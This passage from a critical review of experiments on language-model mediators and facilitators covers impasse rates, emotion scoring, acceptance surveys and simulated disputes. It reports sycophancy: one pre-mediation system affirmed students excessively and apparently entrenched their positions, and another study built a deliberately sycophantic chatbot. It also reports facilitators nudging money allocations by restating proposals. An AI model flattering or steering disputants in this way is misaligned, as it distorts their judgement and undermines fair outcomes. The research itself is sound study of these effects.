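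The models and the crowd workers had nearly the same instructions, which listed five reasons to intervene: personal attacks, deadlock, a misunderstanding, a demand the other side could not meet, and a request from one of the parties. They did not have to speak every turn. The model intervened 7.1 times per dispute and the crowd workers 6.2 times, so the number of messages alone is unlikely to explain any difference in results. The disputants had to exchange eight messages before either could propose a final deal or walk away.

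The matching may have made the groups slightly less comparable. The platform gave any role still empty after ten minutes to a model, so some sellers waiting for a human mediator could have been moved into the other group.

### How much there was to trade

A mediator can find a good trade only if the two sides care about different things. Hale and Gratch gave the machine buyer fixed priorities, taken from the average human buyer in earlier jersey disputes. These were 57 points for the refund, 14 for keeping its own review up, 16 for getting the seller's review removed and 13 for an apology. The average human seller gave the same four issues 38.9, 30.3, 15.7 and 15.1 points, respectively.

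To work out the integrative potential for the buyer and the average seller, multiply their points issue by issue, add up the results, divide by the product of the lists' lengths (each length is the square root of the sum of the squared points), and subtract the answer from one:

IP = 1 − (57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1) / (62.2 × 53.9) = 1 − 3,089 / 3,353 ≈ 0.08

A seller who cares mostly about the bad review might put 20 points on the refund, 60 on the buyer's review and 10 on each of the others. Then:

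IP = 1 − 2,270 / (62.2 × 64.8) ≈ 0.44

The table compares two possible deals for each of these sellers. It excludes apologies and counts a partial refund as half the points for each side.

| Deal | Buyer | Average seller | Seller worried about the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up | 42.5 | 35.2 | 20 |
| Full refund, both reviews come down | 73 | 30.3 | 60 |

With the seller who is worried about the review, moving from the first deal to the second raises joint gains from 62.5 points to 133, and both sides do better. With the average seller, joint gains rise from about 78 to 103, but the buyer gets all of the increase. The seller loses about five points, so a mediator could not honestly recommend the switch to him.

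Real sellers varied a good deal around the average, so some disputes had much more to trade than others. The points are also only a rough guide to what people wanted. When participants restated their priorities after the dispute, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.58 on average.

### Impasse

| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
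| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Crowd worker | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The model had the lowest impasse rate, but the differences are well within what chance could produce (p = .53). The gap between the model and the crowd workers is 10.7 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50 + 0.473 × 0.527 / 55) ≈ 0.097, or 9.7 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the model and a novice mediator runs from about −8 to +30 points. The data are therefore compatible with the model preventing 30 more impasses per hundred disputes than a novice does, or causing 8 more. Compared with no mediator, the gap is 7 points, with an interval from about −11 to +25.

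Hale and Gratch acknowledge that they could not show an effect on impasse. If the true gap were 10.7 points, an experiment would need roughly 340 disputes in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, about six times as many as they had.

### Calmer sellers

The evidence on emotion is stronger. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored each of the sellers' messages on six emotions and a neutral category, with the scores adding up to 1. It gave 0.9 for anger to a message in which a seller typed in capitals that there would be no refund and all sales were final. Hale and Gratch added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness, and compared the totals for the seller's messages directly before and after each intervention.

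This negative score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 around the model's messages, a drop of about a third of a standard deviation, but did not fall significantly around the crowd workers' messages. People often calm down after an outburst anyway, which can make a mediator who speaks up at the worst moment look more effective than they are. To allow for this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have called for a message in the disputes without a mediator, and they found no significant drop at those points either. The changes differed between the three conditions (p = .01).

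Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 around the model's messages. The difference between the conditions was not significant (p = .11), so the rise may not be specific to the model.

The main weakness is the scoring, because GPT-4.1 agreed with people on only some emotions. Crowd workers scored 50 of the sellers' messages in the same way, and GPT-4.1's scores correlated with their average at 0.58 for anger and 0.44 for compassion, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Yet when the researchers analysed the negative emotions separately, fear was one of the two, along with anger, that showed the strongest sign of a difference between conditions. Neither result was significant alone (p = .07 for each).

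According to RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution*, earlier work from the same research group showed that properly prompted models can label emotions accurately. The later check supports this only for anger and compassion, at best.

GPT-4.1 also read the preceding messages when it scored each new one. If those included the mediator's messages, a soothing intervention could have led GPT-4.1 to rate the seller's next message as calmer than it was. Human raters who had not seen the interventions could check this.

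### Joint gains and suggested trades

To study joint gains, Hale and Gratch excluded the disputes without a mediator and tested whether the model's advantage over the crowd workers grew with integrative potential. The estimated advantage did grow, but the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). When they analysed each side's points separately, the effect was significant for the seller (p = .04) but not for the buyer (p = .16). They conclude that the model outperforms novices at realising joint gains, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

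Even if the pattern is real, it may come from extra settlements rather than better trades. An impasse scores zero, so a few more settlements among disputes with high potential, each worth perhaps 130 points, would produce the same pattern. The analysis also leaves out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show whether the model raised joint gains or the crowd workers lowered them.

The model suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the crowd workers who mediated (p < .001). In one message, the model proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, or keep it and receive a partial refund. Either way, both sides would update their reviews. One crowd worker's message that also counted as suggesting a trade-off said only that both sides would have to compromise.

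The model also did most other things more often than the crowd workers, including asking for clarification and evidence. Its messages served about three purposes each on average, compared with one for the crowd workers' messages. Hale and Gratch suggest that the trade-offs may explain the joint gains, but say further studies are needed to confirm this.

The model and the crowd workers both had the parties' priorities listed side by side. From these lists, it takes about a minute to see that a seller worried about his reputation should concede the refund to get the review removed. The crowd workers mostly did not use the lists this way, so the model's advantage is real, but it is an advantage in using priorities that someone has already written down.

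### What the machine buyer changes

Hale and Gratch used GPT-4o as the buyer to produce more disputes that needed a mediator, because many human buyers never show the anger that tends to lead to impasse.

Using GPT-4o as the buyer seems to have changed the dispute a great deal. About one in five jersey disputes between two people ended in impasse, with or without a novice mediator, compared with more than half when GPT-4o was the buyer. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the platform and the participants' countries, so the buyer may not account for the whole difference.

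One dispute that a human mediator failed to resolve shows how the buyer's conduct can decide the outcome. The mediator asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed at once but wanted the buyer to take down the review and apologise. The buyer accepted the return, insisted that the seller remove his review too, and refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller lost patience and said that he didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away. A human buyer might have been more willing to apologise after securing a full refund.

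Using GPT-4o as the buyer may also have given the model mediator an advantage. Every settlement needed GPT-4o's agreement, and a model may respond more readily than an angry customer to a long message with two options and several conditions. The buyer could also have affected the emotion scores, even though these came only from the human sellers. When the mediator spoke after a seller's message, the buyer replied before the seller wrote again. If GPT-5's messages made GPT-4o more conciliatory, the seller may have calmed down in response to the buyer rather than to the mediator.

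*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) notes that few studies have assessed whether models behave like people in adversarial, emotional exchanges. Hale and Gratch do not settle how far their results apply to disputes between two people.

### Live trials in which all the parties are people

Hale and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that someone must test a model mediator between two human disputants before anyone can say definitively how well models mediate. As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have done so with a dispute that the two people had to settle.

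Two projects come close to testing live mediation of a dispute. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes an experiment that pairs people who disagree about a topic and has a model facilitate their live conversation, but the participants have no terms to agree on. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) concerns live interventions by a model to support nonviolent communication between intimate partners, which is closer to rewording than to negotiating a settlement.

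The best evidence from experiments in which all the participants were human comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake across two studies. In the second study, 225 groups each completed three rounds in random order, one with no facilitator, one with a model that mainly summarised, and one with a model that looked for known problems such as agreeing too soon. Each discussion lasted five minutes.

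Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement within the groups. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median score after the first round was already 91 out of 100. Participants nonetheless preferred the rounds with a model, often because they felt it included everyone. Participation, measured by how many messages each member sent, was no more equal than without a facilitator, and members wrote slightly less in total.

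The facilitators did change where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting model than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the transcripts, the models appeared to restate splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and the repetition seems to have given those numbers extra weight. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so another experiment should check it. If the effect is real, a mediator in a dispute over money who keeps restating one side's opening figure could move the settlement towards it without recommending anything.

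Charity allocation is still a mild test, since nobody has wronged anyone. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) added a harder task, in which three people had to form a team and divide real money. The rules gave them unequal bargaining power and ruled out an even split. The groups also discussed a policy and chose a charity together.

The researchers compared two ways of instructing the same model. In the first 144 groups, the model followed prompts that the researchers had written for each task. The researchers then had models analyse those conversations and the participants' feedback, and write a general set of rules for facilitators. Another model compared interventions under successive versions of the rules, and the system kept the rules that helped. In a further 154 groups, the model followed the resulting rules. It spoke 25 per cent less often and wrote 29 per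 cent fewer words than in the first groups. Participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking, and group productivity did not fall.

Those results are encouraging for a quieter mediator, but the two sets of groups took part in separate studies, which may have differed in more than the instructions. A model facilitated both sets, so the comparison cannot show whether either version was better than no facilitation.

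### Preparing one party before the mediation

A mediator who isn't given a list of the parties' priorities has to ask for them. Many mediators do this in pre-mediation, a private conversation with each party before the joint session. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive pre-mediation conversations in civil cases and 61 per cent skipped them in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a system to hold these conversations.

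The system uses GPT-4o in four roles. One instance talks to the party, moving from rapport and preferences to trade-offs and the other side's point of view. A second estimates the party's priorities and mood from what they write, and passes its estimates to the first. A third checks each message before it goes out, and can reject it if it is repetitive or contains more than one question. The fourth writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

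Thirty-eight students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus describe these mediators as professionals, which would make this a rare comparison with trained people, but they do not say how many mediators took part. If one or two held all 18 conversations, the result is weak evidence about mediators in general. Bergen and Kraus also do not say how they divided the students between the groups.

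The students rated themselves on five-point scales before and after the conversation. An asterisk marks a gain that was statistically significant within its own group.

| Rating | Gain with the model | Gain with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 0.67* | 0.64* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 0.80* | 0.73* |
| Confidence in negotiating | 0.34 | 0.91* |
| Readiness to stay true to one's principles | 0.47* | 0.18 |
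| Readiness to handle frustration | 0.60* | 0.45 |

Bergen and Kraus write that the model "uniquely" improved readiness to handle frustration, because the gain was significant in the model's group but not in the human mediator's. But the two gains differ by only 0.15. If the margins of error were, for example, 0.55 for the model's group and 0.60 for the human's, the first gain would range from 0.05 to 1.15, which excludes zero, and the second from −0.15 to 1.05, which includes it. The difference between the gains would have a margin of √(0.55² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.81, so it could lie between −0.66 and +0.96. To claim that one mediator did more than the other, the researchers would have to test that difference directly, as Hale and Gratch did for emotion.

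The same applies to the broader conclusion that the two were comparable. Trust rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, but the study had so few students that it could have missed a large difference. It also had no group that prepared without a mediator, and ten minutes of thinking about their roommates might make people more confident regardless of who asks the questions.

The published averages also raise doubts about the reported numbers of students. If each rating was a single question with whole-number answers, 20 people could not average 3.47, the model group's trust rating after the conversation. All ten of that group's averages fit 15 respondents, and all ten of the human group's fit 11. Missing answers would be an innocent explanation but would make the comparison even weaker.

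The system estimated what people wanted more accurately than the human mediators did, with a root-mean-square error (an average that gives large mistakes more weight) of 0.61 against 0.95. The jersey experiment did not test this skill, and a model that can both draw out priorities and use them would be more valuable than one that can only use them. However, the comparison covered only one invented dispute, in which students had no reason to hide their priorities. The system also talked to only one party, and finding a trade requires knowing what both want.

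The model also affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, nearly twice the human mediators' 18.9 per cent, and students often remarked that it was too positive. This looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the person it is talking to, which is a more serious fault in a mediator than in most chatbots. Students who used the model rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards (up 0.20 on average), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret this as entrenchment, the opposite of what preparation should achieve. It is plausible that the affirmation contributed to the entrenchment, but the experiment did not vary affirmation alone.

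In a second study, the researchers told the model to validate less, challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if the negotiation failed. They also made the checks on its draft messages stricter, which raised the rejection rate from 2.6 to 22.2 per cent. With 22 new students, the affirmation rate fell to 16.8 per cent.

The pattern of significant gains also reversed. Confidence in negotiating now rose significantly, while trust and confidence in the outcome did not. Bergen and Kraus suggest that people may trust a less flattering system less, but with groups this small, results can become significant or non-significant by chance. They also report no new ratings of how important the issues seemed, so it is unknown whether reducing the flattery made anyone more flexible. The roommates in both studies were fictional, so the students never went on to negotiate with them.

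## Survey experiments on accepting a machine mediator or its proposal

The sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment did not know that a model was mediating. In practice, people would usually know before they agreed to mediate, and some might refuse because of it. Survey experiments study how people react to that knowledge. Participants imagine a dispute or play a part in one, and often read a settlement proposal. The researchers randomly vary whether they describe the mediator, or the proposal's author, as a person or a machine. Participants then rate the fairness of what they read and say whether they would accept it.

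### Separating the label from the text

People can judge a proposal differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews an actual peace plan written by the Israeli side. Participants rated the same plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. This tendency to mark down a compromise because the opponent offered it is one reason for a mediator to present terms as their own.

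A study of machine mediators has to separate the effect of the stated author from the effect of the words. Suppose that a person and a model each draft a proposal for a dispute over a rental deposit, and that participants rate the drafts on a seven-point scale. These ratings are invented:

| Who wrote the draft | Participants believe a person wrote it | Participants believe a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
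| A person | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| A model | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The model's draft scores half a point higher than the person's under either label, but participants take half a point off any draft they think a machine wrote. A study that used only honest labels would therefore compare 4.8 with 4.8 and find no difference. A researcher needs all four combinations of author and label to see both effects.

A similar pattern seems to hold for legal advice. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. When the researchers named the source, people were no longer more willing to act on the model's advice.

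People don't always believe the label, though. *Label Over Logic* (2026) tested how stated sources affect people's judgements of fallacies. Some participants suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human, because they seemed too polished or generic. Others decided that a person had written comments labelled as AI, because of typos or emotional language. The measured effect of a label therefore averages over people who believe it and people who don't, and probably understates how much believing that the author is a machine matters.

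In a live discussion, a machine's behavior may matter more than its label. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) introduced the same bot to some groups as "Moderator" and to others as "AI Moderator". The label made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments participants expressed. The bot lowered participants' ratings of how representative the discussion was by similar amounts under both labels (0.185 for "Moderator" and 0.193 for "AI Moderator"), so the word "AI" was apparently not the cause.

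### The Hanyang experiment on court-annexed mediation

The experiment closest to a legal dispute is *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2025), by Hai Jin Park, a law professor at Hanyang University in Seoul and a former judge. In it, 1,000 people took part online in a mediation attached to a court case (court-annexed mediation). Park presented the work in December 2025. As of October 2026, only abstracts appear to be public, and they give no effect sizes.

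Park treated the machine's two roles as separate factors. In the procedural role, a chatbot conducted the mediation, and in the substantive role, AI drafted the settlement proposal. The distinction is useful because a court might let a chatbot collect each side's account but have a person write the terms, or the reverse.

Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first, but noticeably less so after going through the process and seeing the proposal. They often judged the machine-drafted plans fairer and more accurate than the human-drafted ones. Neither the chatbot nor the machine-drafted plan significantly affected their willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process.

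The abstracts do not state whether the human and machine plans contained the same terms. If the terms were the same, participants favored the machine's plan because of its label, perhaps because they thought a computer would be less partial. If the terms differed, the machine may have drafted a better plan. The finding supports quite different policies in the two cases, since a court using machine drafting would benefit from a better plan even if it didn't mention the machine.

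A newer abstract, Park (2026), describes the link to acceptance differently. It reports that perceptions of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated acceptance and satisfaction". This is mediation in the statistical sense, where one variable affects another by way of a third:

total effect on acceptance = direct effect + (effect on perceived fairness × effect of perceived fairness on acceptance)

The two abstracts could both be right, although they look inconsistent. Suppose a machine-drafted plan raises perceived fairness by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, each point of fairness raises willingness to accept by 0.5 points, and the plan affects willingness only through fairness. The plan then raises willingness to accept by 0.15 points. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 on both scales, the margin of error for either comparison is about 0.19, so only the gain in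 fairness would be statistically significant.

The effects may also cancel out. People might find the machine's plan fairer but feel uneasy about signing something a machine wrote. The direct effect would then be negative, and the total effect could really be zero. Choosing between these explanations would require the full results. Even then, Park did not randomly assign perceptions of fairness, and people already inclined to accept the plan may have rated it more generously.

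Explanations had mixed effects. Park compared global explanations, which describe the general rules behind proposals, with local ones, which give the reasons for a specific proposal's terms. In a dispute over a leaking roof, a global explanation might be that proposals divide the cost according to who could have prevented the damage. A local one might be that the tenant should pay a third because she waited three weeks to report the leak.

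Global explanations increased acceptance when a chatbot conducted the mediation, while local explanations reduced it when a person had written the proposal. Perhaps people have some idea of how a human mediator works but want to be told how a chatbot does. A specific reason also gives the tenant something to dispute, though that should be true of machine-written proposals too. These results are probably less reliable than the main ones because they depend on smaller groups. If Park tested every combination of the two roles with a global explanation, a local one and none, each of the twelve groups had only about 83 people.

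Park stresses that parties to a mediation keep the power to decide. People seem less comfortable when the machine has that power. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people evaluate a legal decision and varied only what they were told about its source. Participants who thought an AI judge had made the decision rated its procedure and its treatment of people as less fair. The contrast with Park's results fits the idea that people tolerate a machine better when they can refuse its proposal, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the same machine as arbitrator and as mediator.

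### Whether people would take part at all

A fall in scepticism during the process doesn't help with people who decline to start. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied the decision whether to take part. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the population in age, gender, region and education. The survey was about public deliberation, so the respondents had no dispute to settle.

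Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and detecting disruption. The researchers attributed three of the six to a human facilitator and three to AI. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated the quality of the process using five statements covering whether it was fair, whether they trusted it and whether people like them would be heard.

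Willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and rated quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is small, about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for quality, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Each person saw both kinds of facilitator, which may have enlarged the difference by drawing attention to it, so someone offered only a machine may mind it less.

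The penalty varied with respondents' attitudes to AI. It grew by 0.13 points for each extra point of concern about AI's risks. For respondents with otherwise average attitudes, it was about 0.13 points if their concern was one standard deviation below average and 0.47 points if it was one standard deviation above. The penalty was also small or absent among people who saw benefits in AI or thought it could have humour or morals. Opinions about technology in general made no difference.

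Respondents rated AI about as highly as people for checking facts, but were especially hesitant about having it summarise content, organise arguments and aggregate opinions. The Habermas Machine performs these tasks, yet participants in Tessler and colleagues' study tended to prefer its statements to a human's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may explain the difference, since their respondents only read about AI, while those participants used it. They add that most people deciding whether to join a deliberation will not have used such a system either, so initial reactions still matter.

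Unwillingness to use a machine would matter even more in a dispute, because mediation needs both parties. If one person in five would refuse a machine mediator, and the two parties' attitudes were unrelated, at least one of them would refuse in 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of disputes. The real refusal rate can't be estimated from the German survey, because it measured degrees of interest among people who had no stake in a dispute.

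### Disclosure and general warnings

An organisation could avoid the penalty by not disclosing that its mediator is a machine, but people seem to dislike that too. When participants in *Label Over Logic* ranked kinds of disclosure, they put a human source first, an AI source well below it, and no disclosure last.

Evidence is mixed on whether disclosing that a message came from an AI reduces its influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label than when the same arguments carried a human one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured people's agreement with a policy before and after they read a message about it, and found that an AI label did not reduce the message's effect on their agreement. The measures differ, and people may judge an argument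 weak but still move towards its conclusion. The 2025 label also described the source favourably, as an expert AI model trained in US policy, and a disputant might react less well to "this mediator is a chatbot".

An experiment on real quarrels compared judgement and influence directly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, so it was sycophantic by design. A banner above the chat showed one of three notices, or there was no banner:

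- The chatbot is AI, not human.
- The chatbot is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- The same warning, with a statement that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and be less willing to use it again. Neither warning significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

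In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and belief in being right by a similar 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. The contrast is therefore less sharp than the researchers' conclusion that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The confidence intervals for belief in being right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest, so the warnings may have helped a little. The evidence of no effect is stronger for willingness to repair under the most severe warning, where the interval extends to an improvement of at most 0.09.

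The chatbot spoke to only one side, so it was not a mediator. The closest parallel in mediation is a caucus or a preparatory conversation, like those in which Bergen and Kraus's system flattered students. In such a conversation, a notice about flattery might make a party trust the system less without making them more willing to compromise, and that loss of trust is a drawback if the system has to keep mediating.

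### When a party thinks the machine is biased

Warning people that a model leans against their own side can weaken its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,144 people in the United States. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

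Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, but the message didn't say in which direction. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing political party. Half of these also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

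| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The confidence intervals for the two losses run from 9 to 35 per cent and from 16 to 40 per cent. The general warning made no detectable difference. Complete changes of mind fell from 34.4 per cent with no message to 22.1 per cent with the strongest message.

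Before the experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison proposed three ways a warning might work: people might write less, dismiss the model or argue back. The transcripts mainly support the third, since people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. A second language model scored argumentativeness, but the word count doesn't depend on those scores.

Some of this probably carries over to mediators. Each party to a dispute watches for signs that the mediator prefers the other, and a mediator who suggests terms needs both parties' trust. A suspicious party may argue with the machine as well as with the opponent. The suspicion doesn't have to be correct to have an effect, because the experiment changed only what people read about the model, not the model's instructions. Finding out whether models do favour one side would take other tests. A party who dislikes a proposal could also raise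 the suspicion deliberately, for example by pointing out that the retailer in the dispute pays for the software.

The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to mediation. The model tried to persuade one person of a fixed conclusion, whereas a mediator deals with two people and should have no conclusion in mind. The alleged bias was about national politics, and a tenant might care far more, or far less, about a chatbot that seems to favour landlords. Most importantly, the experiment measured changes of opinion, and a tenant can distrust the mediator, disagree with its reasoning and still take the money because going to court would cost her more.

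### Saying yes and settling

A rating of fairness is a poor substitute for a measure of acceptance. The tenant might accept an offer of half her deposit that she considers unfair, to avoid losing a day's pay in court. Her neighbour might refuse the same offer even though he finds it reasonable, because he has photographs and expects to win the full amount. Their decisions depend on what happens if they say no, which a fairness rating doesn't measure.

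Stated acceptance is a closer measure, but respondents commit to nothing by stating it. In the German survey, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people with less money or with young children to be less willing to join a deliberation. Neither made a significant difference, and people in full-time work were slightly more willing than others. The researchers suspect that a shortage of time or money matters only when people actually have to spend it. If so, the survey measured how people feel about taking part but missed much of what determines whether they turn up.

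Researchers can measure actual acceptance by paying people according to the deal they reach. *AI vs. Human Mediation in Negotiations*, a bachelor's thesis (Li, 2025), did this with 111 groups. In each group, one person proposed how to split 40 units of game money and another accepted or refused, with up to three attempts. After a refusal, some groups got an AI-written suggestion directly. In others, a human mediator decided whether to pass such a suggestion on. At least 95 per cent of pairs in every condition eventually agreed, including all 25 that had no mediator, so neither kind of mediation could have raised the agreement rate much.

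A harder game would be more informative. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment in which people divide 100 points and each has a private fallback amount if they fail to agree, so both sides have a reason to refuse a bad offer. The registration for *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* includes separate measures of acceptance decisions and perceptions of fairness, which would show how often the two differ. Both experiments use algorithms with fixed rules, so they would still need to be repeated with a language model.

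At least one anecdote involves real money. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a dispute between a landlord and a tenant in which the mediator, Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose. It recommended $275,000, which he thought was more than the tenant would pay. Without revealing the figure, he asked both sides whether they would accept it if they reached an impasse. They agreed, went back to negotiating and settled at $270,000.

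The parties were willing to be bound by a machine's figure, which is a stronger commitment than any survey answer. ChatGPT's role was also closer to an arbitrator's, since neither party could have refused the number once talks failed. But they never had to accept it. The prospect of an unknown binding figure seems to have got them talking again, and a sealed figure from a retired judge might have had the same effect.

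## Simulations in which models play the disputants as well as the mediator

Mediations are usually confidential, and experiments with people rarely include more than a few hundred disputes. Some researchers get thousands by having language models play the disputants as well as the mediator. They can then rerun a dispute with a single detail changed. The results carry over to people only if the simulated disputants concede and hold out about as readily as people do.

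### From a case file to a settlement

AgentMediation, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, starts from 330 civil disputes in a database of the Supreme People's Court of China. The published records leave out what the parties said in mediation, so models supply the conversation. Chen and colleagues generated more than 14,000 mediations in this way. A simulation of this kind has five parts:

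- A case file tells the participants what the dispute is about. For AgentMediation, GPT-4o extracted the facts from each court record and people checked its work.
- Role prompts tell each model whom it is playing. They may also set a bargaining style or private goals, such as a ranking of the possible terms that the other parties can't see.
- A rule for turn order determines who speaks next. It can be a fixed sequence or another model's choice.
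- A rule for intervening determines when the mediator speaks. AgentMediation's mediator opens each of up to five rounds of bargaining, while some other systems leave the timing to the mediator.
- An evaluator scores the result. AgentMediation asks each simulated disputant whether it accepts the final terms, and counts a success only if all of them do. A model also rates how far the parties agree and how likely they are to end up in court.

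In one published example, Zhang let a fellow villager, Jian, watch his flock of sheep. The sheep ate chemically treated corn outside a shed belonging to a third villager, Jiang, and 34 of them died, a loss of about 50,000 yuan.

| Disputant | Opening position | Mediator's final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, who owned the sheep | Must receive the full 50,000 yuan | Receives 30,000 |
| Jian, who was watching them | Can pay 10,000 at the very most | Pays 23,500 |
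| Jiang, who owned the corn | Can pay 1,000 at the very most | Pays 6,500 |

Real bargainers also bluff about their limits, but these three abandoned theirs in nearly every round. Jiang said the most he could pay was 1,000 yuan, then 2,000, then 5,000. The arithmetic was also wrong, because Zhang had offered to bear 15 per cent of the loss, but the shares under discussion (47, 13 and 15 per cent) added up to only 75. The final proposal assigned him the missing 25 per cent as well, so he would bear 40 per cent. The mediator had mentioned the shrinking total, but nobody pointed out that it contradicted Zhang's offer, as a real farmer with 12,500 yuan at stake probably would have.

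### What makes a simulated dispute hard to settle

With no special instructions, all the disputants in AgentMediation accepted the final terms in 82 per cent of cases. To study the causes of disputes, Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the case files so that each version added or intensified one type of cause.

| Cause added to the case file | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| External factors, such as a natural disaster or a change of policy | 68% |
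| Legal issues | 61% |
| Conflict over information | 53% |
| Conflict over resources | 47% |
| Misconduct by a party | 36% |

Chen and colleagues connect this order to theories of conflict, in which misconduct provokes anger and an outside threat encourages cooperation. That is plausible, but every added cause made settlement less likely, so the differences may partly reflect how serious a problem the model wrote into each file. Some may also be due to chance. The rounding of the other scores suggests that each success rate comes from about 100 cases. If so, the gap between information and resource conflicts means little. In a separate sample of 100 cases, the version with no added cause succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

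The disputants' bargaining styles had even larger effects. The success rate fell to 11 per cent when every party was instructed to put its own interests first, and rose to 99 per cent when every party was instructed to collaborate. These results mainly confirm that the model follows instructions. In a follow-up test, parties instructed to avoid conflict settled 36 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the time when they were allowed to change their approach during the dispute. A researcher's choice of settings can therefore affect the outcome more than the mediator's actions do.

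In their experiment on mediator expertise, Chen and colleagues defined an "expert" mediator narrowly, as one that could search a database of laws. They scored each mediator on the share of relevant legal provisions it cited. Their main model cited 36 per cent with the search tool and 30 per cent without it. They did not report whether the expert mediators settled more disputes.

To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers had legal experts reconstruct 20 of the mediations from the case descriptions. Experts then compared these reconstructions with simulated versions and saw no difference on most of the 18 features. Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulations are largely indistinguishable from real mediation, but the comparison was with what experts imagined had happened. The experts thought the simulated disputants communicated more effectively in half of the cases,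 and the reconstructed ones in only 5 per cent. This is a little worrying, because people in a quarrel often communicate badly, and a simulation that leaves this out makes the mediator's job easier.

### A mediator that looks for breakdowns

In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a mediator that has to decide for itself when to speak. They adapted six scenarios from the teaching materials of Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. Each has three to six parties, negotiating matters such as the price of a new antidepressant or the use of water in a drought. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, played the parties. Before each turn, every party privately generated thoughts about the discussion, and the party with the strongest motivation to speak did so, unless the mediator stepped in first.

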